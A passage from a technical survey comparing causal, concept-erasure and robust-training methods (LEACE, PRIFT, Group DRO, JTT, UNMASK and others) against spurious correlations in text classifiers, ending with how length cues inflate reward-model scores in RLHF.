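Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, also look for shortcuts in a classifier's mistakes, but use held-out data. If the classifier labels some neutral sentence pairs as contradictions, they probably share something with real contradictions, such as a negation word. ShortcutProbe learns a few directions in the frozen vector from which the final layer would predict "contradiction" for both kinds of pair. It then retrains that layer to minimise

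λ · (loss from the full vector) / (loss from the shortcut directions)

so that the shared features stop being enough for a prediction. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.3% on MultiNLI and from 58.5% to 79.9% on CivilComments.

A feature shared by right and wrong predictions is not necessarily spurious. For example, a sarcastic review and genuine praise may both contain the word "excellent". In a test on chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues found that even random directions worked better than retraining without this term, so only part of the benefit comes from finding real shortcuts.

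### Linear erasure with LEACE

A developer who has recorded Z can try concept erasure, which edits the vector so that a given class of predictor can no longer recover Z from it. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict Z, removes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats until new probes fail. The later *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces this process with a single calculation.

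They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at Z if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of Z. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average output for a group of texts with the same Z equals its output for the group's average vector. If the loss is convex, as the usual ones are, variation around that average output can only increase the expected loss. The classifier therefore does no better than if every text had its group's average vector. When those averages are all equal, this amounts to making the same guess for every text.

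Write μ for the average vector, Σ for the covariance matrix of the coordinates, and c for the covariance of each coordinate with a two-valued Z. If Σ is invertible, the edit is

LEACE(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The first bracket is, up to a constant factor, the best linear prediction of Z from the vector. LEACE subtracts c in proportion to that prediction. This edit changes the vectors less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that equalises the averages.

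Film reviews can illustrate the paper's two-dimensional example. Z is 1 for comedies and −1 for horror films. The first coordinate is 1 for long reviews and −1 for short ones. The four combinations of genre and length are equally common, so length is unrelated to genre. The second coordinate is the first plus Z.

| Review | Original vector | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
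| Long, comedy | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short, comedy | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Long, horror | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short, horror | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The second coordinate averages 1 for comedies and −1 for horror films. The covariance c is (0, 1), and the best prediction of Z is the second coordinate minus the first. Subtracting that prediction from the second coordinate leaves a copy of the first. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also hide the genre, but it would discard information about length too, so the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

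Erasure methods can differ greatly in how much they damage a representation. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

They also erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier recognised, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose again to 0.158.

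The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so later layers of a network may still recover the attribute. A developer can apply LEACE to each layer in turn, fitting each edit to the output of the layers already edited. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the vector is intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

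### When the concept is correlated with the label

Genre and length were unrelated in that example, but a spurious feature is by definition associated with the label. Suppose the first coordinate is sentiment (1 or −1) plus normal noise with variance 1, and the second is genre. Good reviews of comedies and bad reviews of horror films together make up 80% of the data. The covariance of the two coordinates with genre is c = (0.6, 1), where the first entry is nonzero because sentiment is correlated with genre. LEACE then turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − 0.6·x₂, 0).

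| Reviews | Average distance from the boundary, before and after | Accuracy of x₁, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Good comedy, bad horror (80%) | 1, then 0.4 | 84%, then 66% |
| Bad comedy, good horror (20%) | 1, then 1.6 | 84%, then 95% |

Overall accuracy falls from 84% to 71%, although the original first coordinate contained no information about genre beyond what sentiment reveals. The edit also fails to hide genre from anyone who knows the rating, because among good reviews the remaining coordinate now averages 0.4 for comedies and 1.6 for horror films.

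He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for a two-valued label and concept that are associated. An edited vector cannot have equal averages for both values of Z overall, equal averages for both within each label, and different averages for the two labels. With Y and Z coded as 0 or 1, the covariance that LEACE removes consists of

Cov(x, Z) = average covariance within labels + P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) · (μ₁ − μ₀) · [P(Z=1 | Y=1) − P(Z=1 | Y=0)]

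where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors for the two labels. The last term points straight along the difference between the labels, and it grows with the association between Y and Z.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the covariance within each label. In the example, it leaves the sentiment coordinate unchanged and replaces the genre coordinate with a multiple of the sentiment coordinate. Developers need both Y and Z to fit the edit, but neither to apply it to new texts. TC-LEACE corresponds to Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty and LEACE to their marginal penalty, so TC-LEACE suits star ratings, while LEACE suits cases where the text causes the label and a confounder links the label to Z.

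He and colleagues tested the edits on images. In one hospital's X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost through LEACE. Another variant, SPLINCE, equalises the overall averages while preserving the covariance between the vector and the label. The conflict remains, since SPLINCE must leave information about Z within at least one label. Such leftover information may also explain why the gender difference returned in the biographies. LEACE had equalised the averages for women and men overall but not within each profession, so the refitted classifier could use any differences that remained within professions.

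### Probes that learn the wrong feature

A further problem with INLP is that it relies on a probe to find the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use features of the main task even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly.

Their argument concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Take four reviews, with sentiment as the first coordinate and genre as the second:

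- good comedy (1, 1)
- bad horror (−1, −1)
- bad comedy (−1, 3)
- good horror (1, −3)

The second coordinate alone separates comedy from horror with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally separates them with a margin of 1.41, so training yields that probe instead. Removing the probe's direction moves the good comedy and the bad horror film to (0, 0), which erases their sentiment. The other two films move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2). The new first coordinate is half the difference between sentiment and genre, so a sentiment classifier that used only the first coordinate, and therefore ignored genre, now depends on genre.

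Kumar and colleagues confirmed with fine-tuned RoBERTa encoders that removing a feature can also damage a classifier that doesn't rely on it. They trained a MultiNLI classifier to recognise contradictions using only examples with the same value of the negation feature. The classifier had no reason to rely on negation, so a good removal method should have left it alone. But repeated rounds of INLP reduced it to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. Stopping early is not safe either. In a synthetic task where label and concept matched 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy did not drop until after several rounds, and by then changing the concept moved its predictions by about 25 percentage points.

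These experiments kept the final classifier fixed while the vectors changed, which is a harsher test than refitting it. But adversarial training had a similar fault and made a clean classifier start to use the concept. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of success there too. If a concept matches the label 80% of the time, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from a vector that contains only the label.

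LEACE trains no probe, so the margin argument does not apply to it. It still removes task information when Z and Y are correlated, for the reason He and colleagues give. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a clean classifier, meaning one known to ignore the concept, and comparing the method's accuracy on the small groups with the clean classifier's.

### Prototypes made from prompts

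Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, describe the confounder in words instead of training a probe to find it. Their method, PRIFT, uses E5, an encoder that turns both texts and descriptions into vectors. For the restyled Yelp reviews, it works as follows:

1. Encode a prompt for each style, such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway", and scale the vector to length 1. This is the style's prototype, v_z.
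2. Assign each review to the style with the most similar prototype, or use the recorded style if there is one.
3. Compute how far the review's vector h extends along its own style's prototype, α = h · v_z, and average this over all training reviews in that style to get ᾱ_z.
4. Replace h with h − λ(α − ᾱ_z) · v_z.
5. Train a linear classifier to predict the combination of rating and style, starting from weights built from the prompts and giving more weight to groups with a high loss.

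If λ is 1, every Hemingway review ends up with the same component along the Hemingway prototype, and everything orthogonal to the prototype stays the same. Gao and colleagues argue that this preserves more meaning than LEACE or INLP, which remove the confounder's whole direction.

But the edit doesn't erase the style. The deviations α − ᾱ_z average zero within each style, so step 4 doesn't change each style's average vector, apart from an optional rescaling afterwards. By the criterion Belrose and colleagues proved, a linear classifier that could recognise the style before the edit can still do so. In these reviews, the spurious correlation is between the style itself and the rating, so step 5 has to counter it.

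The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without the two main components. The beer reviews rate how a beer feels in the mouth, and the spurious feature is whether the reviewer also comments on aroma or appearance.

| Training | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Restyled Yelp | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.4% | 67.9% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Edited vectors only | 65.8% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 82.1% |
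| Group weights only | 63.4% | 71.4% | 85.6% | 70.0% |
| Both | 74.1% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 93.0% |

The edit helps on three datasets even without the group weights. However, the standard results for CivilComments, MultiNLI and beer reviews are identical to those Zhou and Zhu list for BERT. PRIFT uses E5, so some of the difference may come from the encoder. On beer reviews, the two components lower accuracy by 8 and 20 points when used alone, but raise it by 3 when combined. Gao and colleagues attribute the combined gains to cleaner vectors that make small groups easier to identify, but this doesn't explain why clean vectors alone would lower accuracy. The paper also gives three different figures for PRIFT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (74.1%, 78.1% and 88.1%).

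Assigning texts by prototype gives somewhat lower accuracy than using the true values of Z, which gave worst-group accuracy of 78.2% on CivilComments and 92.4% on Yelp. A probe trained on labels for 10% of the texts reached 70.4% on CivilComments, which was worse than the prototypes, and 91.0% on Yelp, which was about the same.

Prompts written as short descriptive phrases worked better than full sentences beginning "The following is". For the confounder, a description such as "Short, direct, and concise sentences" did about as well as the name Hemingway, so the developer doesn't have to know whose style the confounder is. When Gao and colleagues swapped the positive and negative prompts, worst-group accuracy on Yelp fell to 13.3%. They take this as proof that the classifier follows the meaning of the prompts. It also suggests that training changed the weights only a little, since a linear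 classifier trained on correct labels should normally recover from a bad starting point.

PRIFT assumes that someone can describe the confounder and that its influence lies mostly along one direction in the vector. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture more complex, non-linear influences. They also had language models read the training texts and write the confounder prompts. With GPT-4o's prompts, worst-group accuracy on Yelp was 90.0%, about one percentage point lower than with their own prompts. The two styles in that dataset are unusually easy to notice, and a hospital's abbreviation habits would be a harder test.

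## Comparison with standard robust training

Developers who can tell which texts contain a spurious feature can use robust training without a causal graph. For example, they can train the model on equal numbers of texts from each combination of label and feature. Robust training methods are simple and take little compute, so a causal method has to outperform them to justify its extra assumptions.

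### How the robust methods work

Balanced subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. In MultiNLI the smallest group is the 1,521 entailed hypotheses with a negation word, so balancing the six groups leaves 9,126 of 206,175 examples, or 4.4%. Group reweighting keeps all the data but draws each batch so that the groups are equally common on average.

Idrissi and colleagues point out that when training is short, the two are more alike than they seem. Their best reweighted model for MultiNLI trained for two passes through the data. If each pass draws as many examples as the training set contains, the model trains on each of those 1,521 hypotheses about 45 times but never on about a third of the largest group.

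Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with their MultiNLI benchmark, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. In practice, training gives each group a weight, multiplies it at every step by exp(η · the group's loss), and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose that η is 0.1 and that two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.2 and 1.0. After 20 steps, their weights are 17% and 83%.

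Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation. Once a model has fitted every training example, all the losses are close to zero, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Nguyen's alternative trains the encoder and the final layer on separate parts of the data.

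JTT does without group labels in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train a model for a few passes and collect the set E of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second model with extra weight on E:

λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The first model should learn the shortcut early, so its errors should mostly be examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. If λ is 1, this is standard training. On two image and two text datasets, Liu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

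Two other methods keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the final layer. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) gives extra weight to examples that the model predicted poorly. DFR (deep feature reweighting), described earlier, uses a small dataset with groups of equal size.

| Method | What it does | Group labels used to fit the model |
|---|---|---|
| Label balancing | Makes the labels equally common | None |
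| Balanced subsampling or group reweighting | Makes the groups equally common | Every training example |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | Every training example |
| JTT | Trains again with more weight on the first model's errors | None |
| AFR | Retrains the final layer with more weight on poorly handled examples | None |
| DFR | Retrains the final layer on equal groups | A small balanced set |

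### Conditions for a fair comparison

The table leaves out tuning. Developers choose each method's settings, such as the learning rate, by scoring candidate models on validation data. Idrissi and colleagues chose the model with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over their four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, with JTT losing 20. When all methods had the labels, the best and worst differed by only 11 points, so access to group labels during tuning mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

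A fair test gives every method the same group information. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) states whether each method uses group labels from the training data, the validation data or both. When no group labels are available, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any single class.

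Methods also need equal tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, and ran each five times. For label reweighting on CivilComments, scores for even the five best combinations ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%. A researcher who tried only a handful of settings could have reported a score anywhere in that range.

Even after all this work, their results on MultiNLI are noisy enough that a difference of two or three points between methods can arise by chance. The dataset's three labels are almost equally common, so subsampling to balance them removes only 309 of the 206,175 training examples and should change almost nothing. Yet worst-group accuracy was 64.9% with subsampling and 67.6% with standard training. A single run therefore can't establish which method is better when the difference is this small.

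Results must also be computed on the same groups to be comparable. Koh and colleagues score CivilComments on sixteen groups, but other researchers use four, which distinguish only whether a comment mentions any identity, not which one. A classifier that wrongly flags harmless comments about one small religion may score poorly on the sixteen groups but adequately on the four, where those comments are outweighed by comments about larger identities.

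### Balancing against JTT and Group DRO

Under these conditions, Idrissi and colleagues measured the following worst-group accuracies with BERT. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.3% ± 2.0 | 67.6% ± 1.2 |
| JTT | 67.8% ± 1.6 | 67.5% ± 1.9 |
| Labels reweighted | 67.5% ± 0.6 | 68.0% ± 1.9 |
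| Labels subsampled | 51.2% ± 3.0 | 64.9% ± 1.4 |
| Groups reweighted | 72.0% ± 1.9 | 69.6% ± 1.0 |
| Groups subsampled | 71.8% ± 1.4 | 68.9% ± 0.8 |
| Group DRO | 69.9% ± 1.2 | 78.0% ± 0.7 |

On CivilComments, balancing the groups did at least as well as Group DRO, and balancing only the labels did as well as JTT. Subsampling the labels did badly. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling can discard most of the few examples in the worst group.

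Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is the one large exception. The negation shortcut helps with only a small part of that dataset, so the model still has to learn the rest of the task. Balanced subsampling removes the shortcut but discards more than 95% of the data the model needs to do so. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that Group DRO does better because it can shift weight gradually instead of forcing the groups to be equal.

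Where subsampling works, it is faster than Group DRO and hardly depends on regularisation. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO. When the researchers allowed only weakly regularised models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10 for Group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. Theory explains this difference for linear classifiers. If a classifier can separate the training data perfectly and has no penalty on its coefficients, training converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Reweighting examples doesn't move that boundary, but removing some of them can.

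### CCR and PRIFT against these baselines

Zhou and Zhu's method, CCR, scores coordinates by masking them, and Gao and colleagues' method, PRIFT, describes the confounder in prompts. Both have higher reported worst-group accuracy than most robust methods. The table combines their results. The prompt-only classifier uses PRIFT's encoder and prompts but does not edit the vectors.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Restyled Yelp | Beer reviews |
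|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| JTT | 69.3% | 72.6% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| AFR | 68.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| CCR | 70.7% | 75.2% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Prompts only | 55.6% | 66.1% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| PRIFT | 74.1% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 69.9% | 77.7% | – | – |
| DFR (uses group labels) | 70.1% | 74.7% | – | – |

On CivilComments, CCR beats DFR by 0.6 points and Group DRO by 0.8. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment with only one random seed. In the five-run experiments above, CivilComments scores typically varied by one or two points between runs of the same method, so these leads could easily be due to chance. CCR also scores slightly below the 72% that plain group balancing reached on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, it scores 2.5 points below Group DRO.

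For these two datasets, Zhou and Zhu took the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced AFR, so the methods did not receive equal tuning. Copying scores is common practice, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports the same ones for JTT and AFR. The practice matters because JTT's advantage over standard training depends on who runs the experiment. On MultiNLI, JTT is 4.7 points ahead in the copied scores but level with standard training in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues.

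The groups may also differ. Liu and colleagues scored JTT on the sixteen CivilComments groups, but Zhou and Zhu list only four. If Zhou and Zhu computed CCR's score on those four, it is not directly comparable with JTT's.

The restyled Yelp reviews offer better evidence for CCR, because Zhou and Zhu ran all the methods themselves. CCR leads JTT by 2.9 points and standard training by 3.7, although the test groups are small. They also used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, on 200 beer reviews. Comments on aroma and appearance, which a mouthfeel classifier should ignore, contributed about 0.0016 on average under standard training, 0.0028 under JTT and 0.0002 under CCR. These values are all tiny, and they also depend on how strongly each model's output responds to words in general. JTT's value was higher than standard training's, although the two had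 the same worst-group accuracy.

Gao and colleagues averaged PRIFT's results over five seeds and used the same settings on all four datasets, so heavy tuning can't explain its lead. The lead might come from a better encoder, since the scores listed for standard training, JTT and AFR appear to come from BERT rather than E5. Robust training usually lowers average accuracy, but PRIFT's average accuracy on MultiNLI is 84.1%, compared with 82.4% for standard training.

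The most informative comparison keeps the encoder fixed and adds PRIFT's edit to its group weights, which improved worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. But on CivilComments and MultiNLI, the group weights alone did worse than Group DRO did with BERT, perhaps because PRIFT trains only a linear layer. The comparison still lacks a fine-tuned E5 trained with ordinary Group DRO or balanced subsampling. PRIFT also requires someone to describe the confounder in words, which gives it information that JTT, AFR and CCR lack.

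Causal and robust training can be very similar, as the weighting in CCR shows. Its inverse propensity weights make all groups with the same label count equally, as group reweighting does. Zhou and Zhu describe JTT and AFR as special cases of their weighted loss that estimate the weights differently. If such a method performs well, that supports the weighting, whether or not the justification for it is causal.

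### How UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, combines a causal test with robust training. All the methods above need someone to name the shortcut or have to guess it from a model's errors. UNMASK searches for shortcuts and checks whether the classifier uses them before trying to remove them. For MultiNLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of Python code that is true or false for any sentence pair.
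2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites code that fails. Removing duplicates reduces 625 proposals to 172.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go forward.
4. For each pattern, the program looks at examples that contain it but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often there, the pattern goes on to the next step.
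5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without being told what it should be.
6. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The same lines of code then sort the training data into groups for robust training, so nobody has to assign the groups by hand. One full run on MultiNLI costs about $10. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 kept the right label and 98 removed the pattern.

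The causal part of the method tests whether a model uses a correlated pattern, and its yes-or-no results are less certain than they appear. The "always" and "never" pattern, the only one that neither BERT nor RoBERTa seemed to use, had just 27 usable edits. With so few, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

The code also defines each pattern by a list of words, so an edit can keep the pattern while avoiding the listed words. In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis is that no one knows how to build temples in the pagoda form. The accepted edit uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The list of negation words includes "no" and "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed. A classifier that responds to negation in general would still detect it, so the test would understate how much the classifier relies on negation.

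On CivilComments, the search started from 1,695 proposals. Six of the ten final patterns contain identity words, and together they cover six of the eight identities that annotators had recorded (all except male and female). Others are frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". Removing the insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. But an insult is good evidence of toxicity, so most developers would want a classifier to use it. Developers can use UNMASK to find what a classifier responds to, but they still have to decide which patterns are spurious.

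### Debiasing with the patterns UNMASK found

Ravuru and Srivastava used the verified patterns with several existing methods, running each with three seeds. The methods were DFR, a version of DFR that retrains the whole model, LEACE, JTT and two less familiar ones.

Product of experts trains a small model on the shortcuts alone and, during training, multiplies its probabilities by those of the main classifier. If a negation word alone leads the small model to assign "contradiction" a probability of 90%, the main classifier can reduce the loss on that example only slightly by learning the same shortcut. It therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the shortcuts don't predict. After training, developers use the main classifier on its own. A weighted version also balances the groups defined by each pattern and label. Another method, SCER, from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization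 for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), discourages the encoder from using embedding directions linked to the shortcut.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and, for models trained on MultiNLI, overall accuracy on HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap.

| Method | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
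| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% | – | – |
| DFR, whole model retrained | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% | 59.6% | 75.3% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Product of experts, weighted | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 71.6% |
| JTT | – | – | 58.2% | 72.5% |

DFR performed best on CivilComments. Although its groups came from the automatically discovered patterns, it did about as well as it had previously with hand-labelled groups (70.1%). Both scores use sixteen groups, so the comparison is reasonable. The new score also equals the 71.8% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained by subsampling labelled groups.

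Weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points. Standard BERT had labelled nearly every pair as entailment, and was right on 10% or less of each of the three kinds of non-entailed pair. The weighted method raised accuracy on these to 55%, 19% and 35%, so the model still misclassified most pairs of the last two kinds. The 55% figure had a standard deviation of 18.5 points across the three seeds. RoBERTa started much higher and gained 4 points.

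DFR worked on CivilComments but not on MultiNLI. With BERT on MultiNLI, its ordinary accuracy was 3.4 points lower than standard training's, and its worst-group accuracy was 38%, compared with 62%. Ravuru and Srivastava think that MultiNLI's shortcuts are spread over three labels in ways that a new final layer can't correct. That can't be the whole explanation, since DFR with hand-labelled groups reached 74.7% in the table with CCR. When Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original DFR recipe more closely, BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI was 52%, 72% and 80% with the three seeds.

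However, their worst-group figures for MultiNLI should not be compared with CCR's. They come from a validation set in which the worst group, neutral pairs with negation, has only 87 examples, so one more correct answer raises accuracy on that group by 1.1 points.

LEACE lowered ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points with BERT, which is unsurprising because the patterns it erases are strongly associated with the labels. On CivilComments, it still raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points with BERT.

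JTT has no CivilComments result because standard BERT got only about 3% of the training examples wrong, too few for JTT's second stage to work. Liu and colleagues avoid this by stopping the first model's training early.

### What the causal check added

Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with simpler ways of finding patterns, following each with DFR using BERT on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with single words associated with a label, 65.1% with patterns from a language model that had not been statistically checked, and 68.2% with single words that had passed the statistical checks. UNMASK reached 71.8%, which suggests that longer patterns help.

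The causal check contributed less. It removed one of the ten patterns for BERT, which raised DFR's score from 70.7% (standard deviation 2.8) to 71.8% (standard deviation 1.9). Scores for product of experts, SCER and LEACE changed by less than half a point. The check did not consistently help RoBERTa. So most of UNMASK's improvement on this dataset comes from discovering groups and applying a robust method to them.

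The check was more clearly useful on film reviews, where the statistics flagged words such as "terrible" and "superb" as shortcuts. The edits hardly changed BERT's predictions, so UNMASK rejected them all. Training against eight of the rejected patterns anyway gave 91.9% accuracy on IMDb reviews with DFR and 92.0% with product of experts, close to the 92.1% from standard training, but only 72.2% with LEACE. Results on other review and tweet datasets were mixed, and all these runs used a single seed.

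Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model does not exploit these words as surface cues, but the probability would barely change even if the classifier did use "terrible". An edit has to keep the review negative, so the writer must express the same opinion in other words, and a long review contains many other signs of sentiment. The practical advice from the check was right here, though perhaps because of how the edits work.

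Results for the sixteen CivilComments groups also raise a question about worst-group accuracy as a measure. With product of experts, UNMASK's patterns scored 66.0%, against 69.3% for simple word lists. For all eight identities, UNMASK's version was more accurate on harmless comments than the average of the three simpler searches, and less accurate on toxic ones. Averaged over the sixteen groups, UNMASK's version scored 77.6%, the simpler versions about 78%, and standard training 77.7%. These methods mainly moved errors from one kind of comment to another. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a platform weighs wrongly removed comments against missed abuse.

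### Invariant risk minimisation and wider benchmarks

Earlier comparisons gave little support to causal methods, but they are now mainly of historical interest because they used older models or no text at all. In the 2020 WILDS experiments, Koh and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on CivilComments. IRM reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.3%, well above the 56.0% for standard training but below the 69.2% for label balancing and the 70.0% for Group DRO. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, where the aim was to improve results for the reviewers the model served worst, IRM did slightly worse than standard training.

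*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen training methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. With the same tuning, none beat standard training by more than one point on average. Much of the earlier reported progress had come from unequal tuning.

*Change is Hard* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, language and medical data. The methods helped when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare label, but not when the test data contained groups that were missing from training. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well and required no group labels, so it offers a way around the tuning problem that Idrissi and colleagues found.

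Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested more directly whether a model that uses only causes holds up better in a new place, as it should if causes predict more reliably than other variables. On 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment and similar subjects, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal ones, both where they were trained and elsewhere. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when tested in a new place. This result applies to text only by analogy, because tabular columns such as age and income have meanings that a researcher can sort into causes and effects. The places in these datasets also may not have differed in ways that reversed any correlation.

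Benchmarks have changed less than models in recent work. *Let Samples Speak* still uses MultiNLI and CivilComments, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) uses CivilComments as its only text dataset. BERT remains the usual text encoder.

### Do the benchmarks suit causal methods?

Defenders of causal methods can reply that these benchmarks test problems the methods were not built for. Backdoor adjustment assumes a confounder outside the text, such as the hospital. In MultiNLI and CivilComments, the spurious feature is words in the text itself. No sentence can both contain a negation word and lack one, so the overlap condition fails completely. The benchmarks also score every method on the groups that Group DRO and balanced subsampling receive as input, which favours methods that optimise for those groups.

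A weaker part of the reply is that these test sets rarely reverse a correlation, and adjustment gained most over plain logistic regression when Landeiro and Culotta reversed one. Worst-group accuracy already covers a reversal, because accuracy on a test set made up only of groups where the shortcut misleads can't be lower than accuracy on the worst group. A method that copes well with reversal should therefore also have high worst-group accuracy.

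In Landeiro and Culotta's own comparison, which was also close, balanced subsampling matched adjustment on Twitter but did worse on IMDb. They did not try group reweighting, which would have kept all the data. Tan and colleagues did reverse the correlation between label and source, with real hospitals as the confounder, so their experiments address most of the objection. Balancing was the most reliable approach in their tests, at least with a fully fine-tuned BERT.

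The best result for causal methods comes from Feder and colleagues, who rewrote clinical notes in other caregivers' styles. At new hospitals, this worked better than reweighting. The confounder was real, and the method could use patients' other records, which balancing cannot.

Causal theory also predicts that balancing can do harm when the text causes the label and a confounder links the label to Z. In CivilComments the text causes the label, yet balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points. This doesn't refute the prediction, because nobody has established that a confounder produced the association there. Balancing may also have removed a useful feature, which worst-group accuracy would not reveal if the shortcut had done more damage. A direct test would need a dataset where the text causes the label and the confounder is recorded, such as helpfulness votes with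 product type, and would compare group balancing with the marginal penalty as the mix of products changes.

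## Reward models and large language models as classifiers

Text classifiers also help to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the raters preferred. The reward model then scores new answers, and developers train the chatbot further so that its answers score higher. A spurious cue leads to wrong labels in an ordinary classifier, but in a reward model it also changes what the chatbot writes.

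### How length earns reward

A reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model turns two of these numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ is the logistic function. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Training a reward model on pairs of answers is ordinary two-label classification applied to the difference between the two texts. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to one prompt therefore doesn't change the classification.

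Suppose that each training pair has one correct and one wrong answer, that the correct one is longer in 80% of pairs, and that raters choose the correct one 90% of the time regardless of length. They then choose the longer answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. On questions where the reward model can't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one, it minimizes its training loss by giving the longer one log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 more reward, although no rater cares about length.

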